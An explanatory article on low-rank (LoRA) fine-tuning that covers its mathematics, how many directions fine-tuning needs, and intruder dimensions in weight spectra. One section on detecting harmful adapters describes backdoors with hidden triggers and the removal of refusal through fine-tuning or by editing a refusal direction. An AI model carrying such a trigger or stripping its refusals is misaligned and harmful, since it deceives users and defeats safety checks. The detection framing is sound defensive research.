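# What low-rank fine-tuning changes inside a language model, and how the changes can be detected

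## What is a low-rank update?

Low-rank fine-tuning adapts a large neural network to a new task by adding a small, highly structured change to its weights, the numbers a model learns in training. The best-known method is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) proposed keeping the original weights fixed and training two thin matrices whose product is added to them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists LoRA as the standard method of its kind and its main rivals as niche, rarely used or obsolete.

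The trained matrices fit in a small file called an adapter, which people publish and others load onto a model they already have. Han, Neri and colleagues (2026) point out in *W2T* that many of these files come with incomplete metadata and few details of the training. An adapter might give a model the tone of a customer-service desk, but it might also make the model misbehave when a certain phrase appears or stop refusing dangerous requests. Whether the low-rank form makes such changes easier to find depends on what that form does to the weights.

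### The matrices inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each one, the residual stream. In small models this vector has hundreds of entries, in large ones it can have tens of thousands. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel: each layer "reads" by multiplying the vector by a matrix, and "writes" by adding its result back in. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write one layer, with the normalisation steps left out, as

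h′ = h + Attn(h), and then h_new = h′ + MLP(h′).

Nothing overwrites the stream. What one layer adds stays there unless a later layer adds its negative.

The attention part moves information between tokens and has four matrices. W_Q and W_K turn the stream into queries and keys, and the match between a query and a key determines how much one token takes from another. W_V extracts the information to pass along, and W_O writes it into the receiving token's stream. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) then processes each token separately. One matrix projects the token's vector into a space typically four times as wide, a nonlinear function transforms the result, and another matrix projects it back down. Newer designs add a gating matrix to the MLP or use many MLPs side by side, but the weights are still matrices.

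Full fine-tuning continues training a pretrained model and allows every weight to change. Subtracting the old weights from the new ones gives a weight difference, ΔW, for each matrix. The main drawback is the storage and memory required. GPT-3 has 175 billion weights, so each new task adds another 175 billion numbers to store.

### The LoRA formula

LoRA freezes the original matrix W and puts in its place

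W + (α/r)BA.

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The number r is small, often between 4 and 64, and α is a constant. For an input x, the layer computes Wx as before and adds (α/r)B(Ax). A maps the k input numbers to r numbers, and B maps those r numbers to d outputs. Because the update passes through only r numbers, its matrix ΔW = (α/r)BA has rank at most r. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent input directions that affect its output, which equals the number of independent output directions it can produce.

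A 4096 by 4096 matrix has 16,777,216 entries. At rank 16, A and B together have 16 × (4096 + 4096) = 131,072, or 0.8% as many. Adding up r(d + k) for each adapted matrix gives the total for a whole model. *CrossVLA* (2026) reports 33.55 million trainable parameters for a robot-control model with 128 adapted matrices of hidden size 4096 at rank 32, which matches 128 × 32 × 8192 = 33,554,432. For GPT-3, Hu and colleagues shrank the checkpoint from 350 GB to 35 MB by adapting only the query and value matrices at rank 4. Whether so few directions are enough for a given task has to be tested.

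Training starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so their product is zero and the adapted model begins as an exact copy of the base model. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) shows that the gradient of each matrix has the other matrix as a factor. Because B starts at zero, A's gradient is zero at the first step and only B changes. After that, both can learn. If both matrices started at zero, both gradients would be zero and neither matrix would ever change.

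The factor α/r limits how much the size of the update depends on the choice of rank. Hu and colleagues set α to the first r they tried and kept it fixed. Later experiments cited by He and colleagues favour α = 2r, and some software offers α/√r as an alternative scaling factor. Anyone inspecting an adapter needs to know the factor, because the entries of B and A alone do not give the true strength of the change.

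Practice also varies in which matrices get an update. Hu and colleagues adapted attention matrices and left the MLPs frozen. According to *LoRA*, a page in Hugging Face's documentation for its widely used PEFT library, the default is still to adapt the query and value matrices, with an option to adapt every linear layer. The choice of matrix determines which factor of the update contains directions in the residual stream. These directions are the rows of A for W_Q, W_K, W_V and the MLP's upward matrix, which take their input from the stream, and the columns of B for W_O and the MLP's downward matrix, which add their output to it.

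### A rank-one example

For example, if a layer has two inputs and three outputs, with r = 1 and α = 1, then A is a single row, such as (3, 4), and B is a single column, such as (1, 2, 2). Their product BA has the rows (3, 4), (6, 8) and (6, 8). Each row is a multiple of A, and each column is a multiple of B.

| Input x | Ax | What the update adds, BAx |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 25 | (25, 50, 50) |
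| (1, 0) | 3 | (3, 6, 6) |
| (4, −3) | 0 | (0, 0, 0) |

The input affects the update's output only through the single number Ax. A determines which inputs the update responds to. It responds strongly to (3, 4), weakly to (1, 0), and not at all to (4, −3). B determines what the update adds to the layer's output, which is always a multiple of (1, 2, 2). If B were (0, 0, 1), the update would respond to the same inputs but change only the third output. A rank-16 adapter has sixteen such channels in each matrix it modifies.

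Singular value decomposition, or SVD, finds channels of this kind in any matrix. It writes the matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces

σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

in which v is an input direction of length one, u is an output direction of length one, and the singular value σ is the strength of the link between them. The input directions are all perpendicular to one another, as are the output directions, and the strongest piece comes first. In the example A has length 5 and B has length 3, so the SVD has one piece, with v = (0.6, 0.8), u = (1/3, 2/3, 2/3) and σ = 15.

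Adding a weaker channel of strength 3, which reads from (0.8, −0.6) and writes to (2/3, 1/3, −2/3), gives a matrix with the rows (4.6, 2.8), (6.8, 7.4) and (4.4, 9.2). The SVD recovers both channels, with singular values 15 and 3, although they are hard to see in the six numbers themselves. Dropping the weaker channel leaves the rank-one matrix closest to the sum. A trained 4096 by 4096 weight matrix generally has 4096 nonzero singular values, whereas a rank-16 update has at most 16.

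### When two directions count as similar

Researchers compare directions using cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. The inputs in the table have cosines of 1, 0.6 and 0 with the update's input direction. For each, the size of the update's output is σ times the input's length times this cosine. For (1, 0) that is 15 × 1 × 0.6 = 9, which is the length of (3, 6, 6).

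Whether a cosine is high depends on the number of dimensions. If we rotate the axes so that one of two random unit vectors in d dimensions lies along the first axis, their cosine is the first coordinate of the other vector. The squares of that vector's d coordinates add up to 1, and by symmetry each square averages 1/d, so a typical coordinate is about 1/√d in size. This is 0.71 in two dimensions and 1/64, or about 0.016, in 4096 dimensions, where the probability of a cosine above 0.1 or below −0.1 is less than one in a billion. Random directions in a large model are therefore nearly perpendicular, and a cosine of 0.3 between two of its singular vectors is very unlikely to be due to chance.

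The directions in a trained model are not random. Elhage and colleagues found that token embeddings, the vectors with which the residual stream starts, occupy a fairly small fraction of the available dimensions. Vectors concentrated in the same small part of the space will have higher cosines than the formula gives, even if they have no interesting connection.

### Why B and A mean nothing on their own

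Double B in the example and halve A. The column is now (2, 4, 4), the row is (1.5, 2), and the product is what it was. At higher ranks there is far more freedom. For any invertible r by r matrix R,

(BR)(R⁻¹A) = BA,

so one can mix the r columns of B together almost at will, provided one undoes the mixing in A. The model behaves identically. Column 5 of B is therefore not a thing that an adapter has in any lasting sense; in the words of *Learning Adapter Rank via Symmetry Breaking* (2025), "rank indices carry no intrinsic identity".

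A common way to judge the importance of one rank coordinate is to delete it and measure how much the update changes. This test can mislead badly. In *Same Function, Different Gradients*, Kim (2026) proves that for the same BA, the change can be any size from the smallest singular value upwards, without limit, depending on which B and A the file contains. In the example with strengths 15 and 3, deleting one coordinate could change the matrix by 3 or by 3,000.

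The remedy is to work with the product BA, or with quantities that depend only on it. *Asymmetry in Low-Rank Adapters of Foundation Models* (2024) compares adapters by the subspaces that their factors span, which R does not change. Han and colleagues convert every adapter to its SVD, which is the same for all versions of B and A, apart from the signs of the vectors and the choice of vectors when singular values are equal. They can do this without building the full matrix. A standard factorisation (QR) splits B into a matrix with perpendicular unit columns times an r by r matrix, and does the same for the transpose of A. Multiplying the first r by r matrix by the transpose of the second gives a matrix with the nonzero singular values of BA. At rank 16, this means computing the SVD of a 16 by 16 matrix, which a laptop can do for every layer of a large model.

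### Adapter files and merged checkpoints

A low-rank update can reach a user in two forms, one of which is an adapter. Hugging Face's *PEFT checkpoint format* describes the adapter as a weights file with the A and B matrices and a small configuration file that can record r, α, the names of the adapted matrices and the base model. The adapter is useless without that base model, but a user who has both can switch the update on and off and compare the two behaviours directly. The weights file can also contain layers that the developer chose to retrain in full, which an inspector who looks only at the low-rank part would miss.

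The other form is a merged checkpoint. The developer computes W + (α/r)BA for each matrix and saves the whole model, which then runs slightly faster because there is no separate product to compute. The merged checkpoint does not contain B and A, and nobody can undo the merge from it alone, because the sum of a full-rank W and a rank-16 update is an ordinary full-rank matrix. Someone who has the original base model can subtract its weights to recover ΔW, which is low-rank apart from small rounding errors. Without the correct version of the base model, there is no such simple way to recover the update.

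### Other ways to train a few parameters

*Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP* (Houlsby, Giurgiu and colleagues, 2019) used the word "adapter" before LoRA existed, for small new layers inserted into the network. Each layer projects the vector down to a few dimensions, applies a nonlinear function and projects it back up. These bottleneck adapters came within 0.4% of full fine-tuning on a set of language tests while adding 3.6% to the parameters. However, the nonlinear step prevents them from being merged into the existing matrices, so they slow the model down. Prefix tuning instead adds trained "virtual tokens" to the keys and values at each layer, which takes up some of the model's context length. Neither method changes the existing weights, so there is no ΔW to examine.

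DoRA (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) is much closer to LoRA. It splits each weight matrix into magnitudes and directions, trains the magnitudes separately and uses a LoRA update for the directions. The result can still be merged into the base weights, but ΔW can have a rank far above r, because rescaling the parts of a full-rank matrix by different amounts is not in general a low-rank change. There are dozens of other variants. In more than 3,000 experiments comparing 20 of them, He and colleagues found that plain LoRA with well-chosen settings matched or beat most.

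### Backdoors, refusal and the scoring of detectors

A backdoor is a behaviour that someone trains into a model to appear only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as a rare word, a phrase or a style of writing. For example, a coding assistant with a backdoor might write sound code for everyone except users who mention a certain company. Ordinary testing tends to miss backdoors because testers do not know the trigger.

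Chat models are trained to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning can remove this behavior, and so can editing the weights directly, because in many chat models a single direction in the residual stream strongly influences refusal. Barez and colleagues warn that a direction that can steer refusal need not be the only place where the model represents it.

Researchers usually score detectors for such changes by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen bad item a higher score than a randomly chosen good one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect separation. AUROC doesn't depend on how rare bad items are. Suppose 10 adapters in a collection of 10,000 are malicious, and a detector catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of the rest. Its AUROC would probably be above 0.9, but it would flag about 500 harmless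 adapters along with 9 malicious ones.

Han and colleagues tested how much one can learn from an adapter's weights without running the model. They trained adapters on photographs of faces, then tried to predict attributes of the faces from the weights. A simple network that took the raw entries of B and A as input had an AUROC of 0.516, hardly better than guessing, while their own method, which starts from the SVD, scored 0.896. The two networks differ in more than their input, so the arbitrary choice of B and A may not account for the whole gap. But a third network, with the R-symmetry built into its layers, scored 0.895, which suggests that this choice accounts for most of it. Results were worse on adapters for a small Llama model, where the task was to predict which emotions the training texts expressed. The SVD-based method scored 0.613 and the third network scored 0.478.

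## How many directions does fine-tuning need?

LoRA can match full fine-tuning only if a few directions per matrix are enough for the task. Hu and colleagues took this hypothesis from earlier work on a related quantity, the number of free parameters that fine-tuning needs.

### Intrinsic dimension

Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, measured that number. They froze all the weights θ₀ of a pretrained model and trained only a short vector z of d numbers, which a fixed random map P spreads over all the weights:

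θ = θ₀ + Pz.

With d = 1, training can only move the model along one random line through the space of possible weights. A larger d adds more random directions. The intrinsic dimension is the smallest d at which training reaches 90% of the score of full fine-tuning. If full fine-tuning gets 85% of answers right, the threshold is 76.5%.

RoBERTa-Large, a language model with 355 million weights, needed 207 parameters to learn to recognise paraphrases from about 3,700 sentence pairs. It needed 774 for a similar task with 363,000 pairs of questions. The smaller BERT-Base needed 1,608 and 8,030 for the same two tasks. Larger models generally needed fewer parameters, and the number also fell as pretraining went on. This suggests that fine-tuning has less to add when the model has learned more in pretraining.

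The 90% threshold is less demanding than it sounds, because guessing already gives 50% on a two-way task. If full accuracy is 85%, the threshold is 76.5%, which is only about three quarters of the way from 50% to 85%. On the other hand, the directions were chosen at random, and better ones might reach the threshold with fewer parameters.

Intrinsic dimension is also different from rank. Each column of P, reshaped into the model's matrices, generally gives full-rank changes. The 207-parameter update therefore changes every direction of every matrix, but only 207 numbers control the proportions. A rank-one LoRA update changes one direction per matrix but trains every entry of that direction, which takes millions of parameters in a large model. The small intrinsic dimension therefore made it plausible that a low-rank update would be enough, but did not demonstrate it.

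### The directions LoRA learned in GPT-3

Hu and colleagues tested the hypothesis by varying the rank. When they updated GPT-3's query and value matrices, the model turned questions into database queries with 73.4% accuracy at rank 1 and 73.5% at rank 64. When they updated only the query matrices, accuracy was 68.8% at rank 1 and 70.5% at rank 4, so the rank a task needs depends on which matrices are updated.

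Hu and colleagues then checked whether a rank-8 and a rank-64 adapter for the same task had learned the same directions. Their measure takes the top i input directions of one adapter and the top j of the other, adds up the squared cosines between all the pairs, and divides by the smaller of i and j. The score is 1 if the smaller subspace lies inside the larger one and 0 if the two are perpendicular. The top directions of the two adapters scored above 0.5, while a pair of random directions in GPT-3's 12,288 dimensions averages less than 0.0001. The other directions overlapped much less than the top ones. They concluded that the top directions are the useful ones and that the rest may be mostly noise from training.

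One weakness is that the directions were ranked by the SVD of A alone rather than of the product BA, so their order depends partly on the arbitrary split between B and A.

A second measurement compared the update with the original matrix. If U and V hold the output and input directions of ΔW, then UᵀWV is a small table of how strongly W already links those inputs to those outputs. The Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, gives its overall size. For the query matrix in the 48th of GPT-3's 96 layers, the sizes were:

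| | Rank 4 | Rank 64 |
|---|---|---|
| W along the update's directions | 0.32 | 1.90 |
| W along its own strongest directions | 21.67 | 37.71 |
| W along random directions | 0.02 | 0.33 |
| The update ΔW itself | 6.91 | 3.57 |

The amplification factor is the size of ΔW divided by the size of W along ΔW's directions. It is about 21.5 at rank 4 and about 2 at rank 64. Hu and colleagues interpret this as LoRA strengthening links that are useful for the task but weak in W.

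The high factor alone does not support that reading, because an equally large update in random directions would have a factor of about 345. W is sixteen times as strong along the rank-4 update's directions as along random ones, which is better evidence. The links were probably there before fine-tuning, but these figures come from one matrix in one model.

### The rank of full fine-tuning's change

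Full fine-tuning has no limit on rank, so its weight difference shows how training changes the weights without that limit. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024) measured this difference in Meta's Llama-2-7B during further training on up to 20 billion tokens of Python code.

Biderman and colleagues counted how many singular vectors it takes to account for 90% of the variance, which is the sum of the squared singular values. Counting nonzero singular values wouldn't help here, because a trace of noise makes all of them nonzero. In the earlier example, the strengths 15 and 3 have squares of 225 and 9. The first channel makes up 96% of the total, so the count is 1 although the exact rank is 2.

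The number of directions can depend heavily on how they are counted. *Planning vs Reasoning* (Redkar, 2024) reports two average effective ranks for the same set of GPT-2 adapters, about 18 with an entropy-based formula and 158 with a cutoff. Ranks from different papers are comparable only if the papers use the same method.

In Llama-2-7B, the number of directions needed was already 10 to 100 times typical LoRA ranks after 0.25 billion tokens, and it grew with further training. It was higher in the MLPs than in attention, and lower in the first and last layers than in the middle. In one 4096 by 4096 query matrix, the original weights need around 2,000 directions to reach 90%, and the singular values of the weight difference fell off about as slowly as those of the original weights.

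LoRA also performed worse on this task. After 20 billion tokens, a rank-256 adapter solved 22.4% of the programming problems in the HumanEval benchmark, against 26.3% for full fine-tuning. LoRA did better with a smaller dataset of 73 million tokens of programming questions and answers. Rank 16 reached 35.8% and rank 64 reached 41.7% after four passes through the data, while rank 256 reached 49.8%, about the same as full fine-tuning's best result (49.7%). On maths questions and answers, rank 64 came within two percentage points of full fine-tuning.

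### Why matching performance does not require matching rank

Many changes to the weights can produce nearly the same behaviour, and full fine-tuning does not specifically favour those with a low rank. Changes along input directions that rarely occur in the text have little effect on the output, so training does little to remove them. Common optimisers such as Adam also move all the weights by similar amounts at each step, even where the gradient is mostly noise.

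The number of directions needed to capture 90% of the variance in a weight change can depend mostly on noise. Suppose the useful change to a 4096 by 4096 matrix is a single direction of strength 1, and training also adds independent random noise with nine times as much total variance. The noise is spread across so many directions that the strongest has a strength of only about 0.09. Capturing 90% of the variance then takes about 2,000 directions, even though a rank-one adapter could supply the whole useful change. Biderman and colleagues found that adding weak random noise to a weight matrix gave singular values similar to those of full fine-tuning. They acknowledge that a low-rank solution may exist even where training does not usually find it, and that their count covers only continued training on code.

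Noise probably doesn't fully explain the code results, because higher ranks improved those scores. A more direct test is to delete most directions from a finished update and see what the model can still do. Researchers have done this after reinforcement learning, in which a model writes its own answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) describes taking the SVD of each ΔW, keeping only the strongest piece, scaling it up to the size of the full update and adding it to the base model. According to *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026), the resulting model reasons virtually as well as the fully trained one, and restoring more pieces changes little.

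The procedure scales up the strongest piece, multiplying it by five if it holds 4% of the variance. The test therefore shows that one direction per matrix can be enough if the change along it is large, but not that the other directions did nothing during training. In *Low-rank Optimization Trajectories Modeling for LLM RLVR Acceleration* (2026), the top direction made up a larger share of the update under LoRA than under full fine-tuning.

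### When LoRA matches full fine-tuning

*LoRA Without Regret* (2025), a study by the AI company Thinking Machines, gives the clearest account of when a low rank is enough. It compared LoRA at ranks from 1 to 512 with full fine-tuning on Llama and Qwen models, and searched for the best learning rate in each case. The best learning rate for LoRA was about ten times that for full fine-tuning, so a comparison that uses the same learning rate for both puts one of them at a disadvantage.

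High-rank LoRA and full fine-tuning improved at nearly the same pace on instruction-following and reasoning datasets. Lower-rank adapters kept up at first and then fell behind, and the lower the rank, the sooner this happened. Thinking Machines attributes this to the adapter running out of capacity. LoRA also did worse than full fine-tuning when each training step used a large batch of examples, and raising the rank did not help.

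A rough calculation shows how capacity could explain the results on code. Earlier experiments found that networks can store about 2 bits per parameter, and memorising ordinary text takes at most about 1 bit per token. A rank-256 adapter on all the attention and MLP matrices of Llama-2-7B has about 640 million parameters, enough for some 1.3 billion bits. That is far less than the 20 billion bits that the Python code might contain, but far more than the 73 million in the questions and answers. The figures for the training data are upper limits on what the adapter needs to store, since a model can learn a skill without memorising its training text.

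Reinforcement learning needs much less capacity. A single right-or-wrong reward supplies at most about one bit of information, however long the answer is. Thinking Machines trained on about 10,000 maths problems with 32 answers each, which gives at most about 320,000 bits, while a rank-one adapter for Llama-3.1-8B has 3 million parameters. In these experiments, rank-one adapters matched full fine-tuning.

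### Which matrices to adapt

The choice of which matrices to adapt can matter more than the rank. In Llama-3.1-8B, Thinking Machines found that a rank-128 adapter on the MLPs alone beat a rank-256 adapter on attention alone, although the two have about the same number of parameters (0.24 and 0.25 billion). Adding attention to the MLP adapter brought no further gain. Biderman and colleagues also found that attention-only adapters did worse on code and that most of the benefit of adapting everything came from the MLPs.

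Hu and colleagues matched full fine-tuning on GPT-3 by adapting only the attention weights, but on easier tasks. For harder tasks, the PEFT library's default of adapting only the query and value matrices looks like a poor choice.

Thinking Machines offers a tentative explanation. Early in fine-tuning, how much learning one token affects the prediction of another depends on the dot product of their gradients. The matrices with the most parameters contribute most to that product, and in these models they are in the MLPs. An adapter that leaves out the MLPs would therefore learn differently from full fine-tuning from the start.

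### Rank one and below

A rank of 1 can also be enough for supervised training, in which the model learns to imitate given text. In *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025) trained a rank-1 adapter for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 worked solutions written by DeepSeek R1, a model that reasons at length before answering. They adapted all seven attention and MLP matrices in each of the 64 layers, which added less than 0.03% to the parameter count.

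| Benchmark | Base model | Rank-one adapter | Full fine-tuning | Share of the gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 23.3% | 50.0% | 60.0% | 73% |
| MATH-500 (competition maths) | 83.4% | 91.0% | 92.2% | 86% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 49.0% | 58.1% | 59.1% | 90% |

The percentages in the last column are less precise than they look. AIME has only 30 problems, and its 73% comes from the adapter gaining 8 problems where full fine-tuning gained 11. On GPQA-Diamond, their scores differ by two questions. Still, the adapter recovered most of the gain on all three tests. Performance dropped severely when Ward and colleagues removed the adapter's MLP parts, but the model still outperformed the base model when they removed the attention parts instead.

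Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went much further with a method called TinyLoRA. It takes the top two singular directions on each side of every weight matrix, and lets training change only how strongly they are linked. A few trained numbers, v₁ to v_u, control those links through fixed random 2 by 2 matrices P₁ to P_u:

ΔW = UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + v_uP_u)Vᵀ.

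Different weight matrices can share the same trained numbers, so a whole model can have as few as one.

Reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 76% to 91% by training just 13 numbers (26 bytes). Supervised training with 13 numbers reached only 83%. Morris and colleagues suggest that supervised training forces a model to store irrelevant details of the example solutions, whereas rewards indicate what matters for the answer.

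The 26 bytes probably did not teach the model much mathematics. In a second setup, the same model scored 88.2% on GSM8K before fine-tuning, and training 13 parameters raised this to 91.8%. Part of the larger gain in the first setup may therefore have come from answering in a more suitable form. Morris and colleagues propose that the model already had the knowledge and that training changed its style, for example by making its answers longer. However, the average score on six maths benchmarks in the second setup rose from 40.3% to 50.1%, compared with 55.2% for full fine-tuning, so the effect was not limited to one easy test.

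The result also depends heavily on the model. Llama models needed about ten times as many parameters as Qwen models for the same performance, and Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining. *How Low Can You Go* (Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models. On MATH-500, TinyLoRA with 256 parameters raised Qwen2.5-7B's score by 16.9 points, while a rank-32 LoRA adapter with 81 million parameters raised it by 28.5 points. Ordinary reinforcement learning with four parameters or fewer raised the scores of Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek base models by at most 1.9 points.

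TinyLoRA changes W only along its strongest directions, whereas the LoRA updates in GPT-3 mostly boosted weak ones. The models and tasks differ, but the contrast suggests that fine-tuning may not require one particular set of directions.

### How a few weight directions become many activation directions

For any input, a LoRA update can change the output of its matrix only along the r columns of B and their combinations. If the rest of the network were a chain of matrix multiplications, the network's final output could also change in at most r directions. A later matrix W₂ would turn a change along b into a change along W₂b, which is still a single direction.

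The nonlinear steps remove the limit. Suppose an MLP has three hidden units and a nonlinear function that replaces negative numbers with zero, and a rank-one update adds (1, 2, 2) to the hidden values of three different tokens:

| Hidden values before the update | Hidden values after the update | Change after the nonlinear step |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | (2, 3, 3) | (1, 2, 2) |
| (−3, 1, 1) | (−2, 3, 3) | (0, 2, 2) |
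| (1, −3, 1) | (2, −1, 3) | (1, 0, 2) |

The update is the same each time, but the last column contains three independent directions because a unit that stays below zero outputs zero. A real MLP has thousands of hidden units, and different ones are active for different tokens. The downward matrix then carries these varied changes into the residual stream.

Attention has a similar effect. A rank-one change to W_Q alters how much a token takes from each of the others, so the change in its attention output is a new mixture of the information those tokens hold. Later layers then apply their own nonlinear steps to the altered residual stream.

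The effects of updates to different matrices also accumulate. Ward and colleagues' adapter has 448 rank-one parts. The 128 in the W_O and MLP downward matrices write directly to the residual stream, each along its own direction, and the other 320 affect it indirectly, through attention or the MLPs' nonlinear step. Someone who inspects this adapter's weights will find one direction per matrix, but the activation differences deep in the model can point in many more directions.

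## What new directions does LoRA put into the weights?

Merging a LoRA adapter adds a few directions to a weight matrix that already has thousands. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) compared the singular vectors of language models before and after fine-tuning in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*. They found that after LoRA, some of the strongest singular vectors resembled none of the original ones. They called these vectors intruder dimensions, found almost none after full fine-tuning, and linked them to forgetting.

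### How to count intruder dimensions

Let x₁, x₂, … be the singular vectors of the original matrix and y a singular vector of the fine-tuned matrix. Then y is an intruder dimension if

maxᵢ cos(y, xᵢ) < ε,

where ε is a similarity threshold, often 0.5. The sign of a singular vector is arbitrary, so only the size of the cosine matters.

The counting procedure computes the SVD of the original and fine-tuned matrices. It then compares each of the k strongest output directions of the fine-tuned matrix, usually the top ten, with every output direction of the original. If the highest cosine is below ε, the direction counts as an intruder. The total for the model is the sum of the counts for all the matrices.

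In a square matrix, the original directions cover the whole space, so an intruder must be a mixture of them. Its squared cosines with all the original directions add up to 1. When ε = 0.5, each squared cosine must be below 0.25, so an intruder has to mix at least five original directions.

The restriction to the strongest directions matters because most of the weaker directions in a large matrix have neighbours of nearly equal strength, which makes them easy to change. If a matrix stretches two directions by 5.00 and 5.01, a change of 0.01 can rotate the two singular vectors by about 30 degrees. *Maximizing Capacity Utilization of LoRA Adapters for Mitigating the Learning-Forgetting Trade-off* (2026) compares all the directions of three MLP matrices in a small Qwen model. After either LoRA or full training of those matrices, about 96% of the directions had no strong match in the originals.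 The two methods differed in how strong the unmatched directions were.

Wang, Gu and Huang (2025), in *VeFA*, object that cosine similarity depends on the order of a network's hidden units. Reordering the units, along with the weights that connect to them, changes the singular vectors but not the model's behaviour. This objection matters little when comparing a model with its own fine-tuned version, because nothing in training favours reordering the units. Their alternative definition also counts a direction as an intruder only if it lies almost entirely outside the space spanned by the original matrix's leading output directions. It therefore excludes an even mixture of five leading directions, which Shuttleworth and colleagues would count as an intruder.

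### Which models have them

Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa-base, a small language model, on six text-classification tasks at ranks from 1 to 64. They also examined the code and maths versions of LLaMA2-7B that Biderman and colleagues had trained, and some public LLaMA-7B models that follow instructions.

With LoRA, RoBERTa had intruders among its ten strongest directions at ranks up to 16, but few or none at rank 64. LLaMA2-7B still had them at rank 256, but a maths adapter of rank 2048 had none. Full fine-tuning produced almost none, even with ε between 0.6 and 0.9, values that make it easier for a direction to count as new.

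Shuttleworth and colleagues changed the learning rate along with the rank in their RoBERTa experiments, so these results don't establish that a higher rank alone prevents intruders. They set α = 2r and kept the product of α and the learning rate at 0.0024, which gave the rank-1 adapter a learning rate of 0.0012 and the rank-64 adapter a rate of about 0.00002. In a separate test at rank 8, higher learning rates produced more intruders.

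In *The Intruder Threshold*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) kept the learning rate fixed and found the opposite trend in Mistral-7B. The share of adapted matrices with at least one intruder rose from 49% at rank 8 to 66% at rank 64 and 91% at rank 256. So a higher rank does not in itself prevent intruders over this range.

### How they grow

Intruders develop gradually. In a matrix that Shuttleworth and colleagues followed through training, the intruders' singular values increased, they moved up the ranking, and their directions kept changing. More training data produced more intruders at rank 8, but at rank 1 the number was about the same for every dataset size. Five random seeds gave nearly identical counts.

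Even high-rank adapters had intruders when the scaling factor α was fixed at 8. For a rank-768 adapter, the effective rank of the update (by the entropy-based formula) was above 100 with α = 2r but below 50 with α = 8, so a high nominal rank does not guarantee that training uses many directions. Training only B, with A frozen and all of A's singular values equal, sharply reduced the number of intruders. This may be because multiplying two trained matrices tends to widen the gap between strong and weak directions.

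Variants of LoRA have intruders too. Shuttleworth and colleagues tested four of them on RoBERTa:

- AdaLoRA gives different matrices different ranks.
- LoRA+ trains B at a higher learning rate than A.
- PiSSA starts A and B from the strongest singular vectors of W.
- VeRA keeps two random matrices fixed and trains only vectors that rescale their outputs.

All four variants produced intruders, and PiSSA produced many, perhaps because it directly modifies the strongest directions. At rank 64, the variants tended to have very few. *Beyond LoRA* (Cadenhead, McGee and colleagues, 2026) found that methods produced more intruders with chaining, which merges a trained adapter into the weights and then trains a new one on the same task, than without it.

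### A single direction in a random matrix

An update direction has to reach a certain strength before it appears as a new singular vector. The simplest case is adding a "spike", a rank-one update of strength θ with random input and output directions, to a large n by n matrix of independent random numbers with variance 1/n. Before the update, the matrix's singular values fill the range from 0 to 2.

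Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2011), in *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations*, proved that the result depends on whether θ exceeds a threshold, which is 1 for this matrix. Below the threshold, the top singular value stays at 2 and its singular vector is nearly orthogonal to the spike. Above it, the top singular value rises to θ + 1/θ, and its singular vector has a cosine of √(1 − 1/θ²) with the spike. These formulas are exact in the limit of large matrices.

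| Strength of the spike | Top singular value after adding it | Cosine of the top singular vector with the spike |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 2.17 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 0.87 |
| 4 | 4.25 | 0.97 |

A spike of strength 2 produces a singular value of 2.5, well above the old maximum. In a 1000 by 1000 matrix, the cosine between the spike and an old direction is typically about 0.03. The new singular vector is mostly the spike, and the rest is spread over many old directions, so the vector resembles none of them and counts as an intruder.

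A change of the same total size could instead be random noise spread evenly over the matrix. The squares of its million entries must add up to 2² = 4, so each entry is about 0.002 in size. The noise has a top singular value of about 2 × 0.002 × √1000 ≈ 0.13. Adding it to the original gives another random matrix with slightly larger entries, so no new direction emerges and the top singular value rises from 2 to only 2.004.

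Even a low-rank update can stay below the threshold this way. If sixteen perpendicular channels share the total equally, each has a strength of 2/√16 = 0.5.

### The threshold in a trained matrix

Trained weight matrices are not random, but Xie and Alanwar use the same theory to compute a threshold θ̄ from the singular values of each one. For a square matrix with singular values σ₁ to σ_p, let

φ(z) = the average of z/(z² − σᵢ²) over all i.

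A spike of strength θ, in random directions, produces a new singular value at the point z above σ₁ where φ(z) = 1/θ. Because φ decreases as z rises, the weakest spike that can emerge is the one whose solution lies right at the top of the old spectrum. This gives

θ̄ = 1/φ(z₀),

with z₀ just above σ₁. In the random example φ(2) = 1, so the threshold is 1, and φ(2.5) = 0.5, so a spike of strength 2 emerges at 2.5. Matrices that are not square need a correction for their shape.

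The threshold depends on the whole spectrum. If many singular values lie close together just below the maximum, φ is large there and even a weak spike can emerge. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi show that any spike will emerge if all the singular values are equal. When only a few singular values lie near the top, the threshold is higher. Shuttleworth and colleagues had used a simpler condition, that the new direction must be stronger than σ₁. This is stricter than necessary in the random example, where the threshold is half of σ₁.

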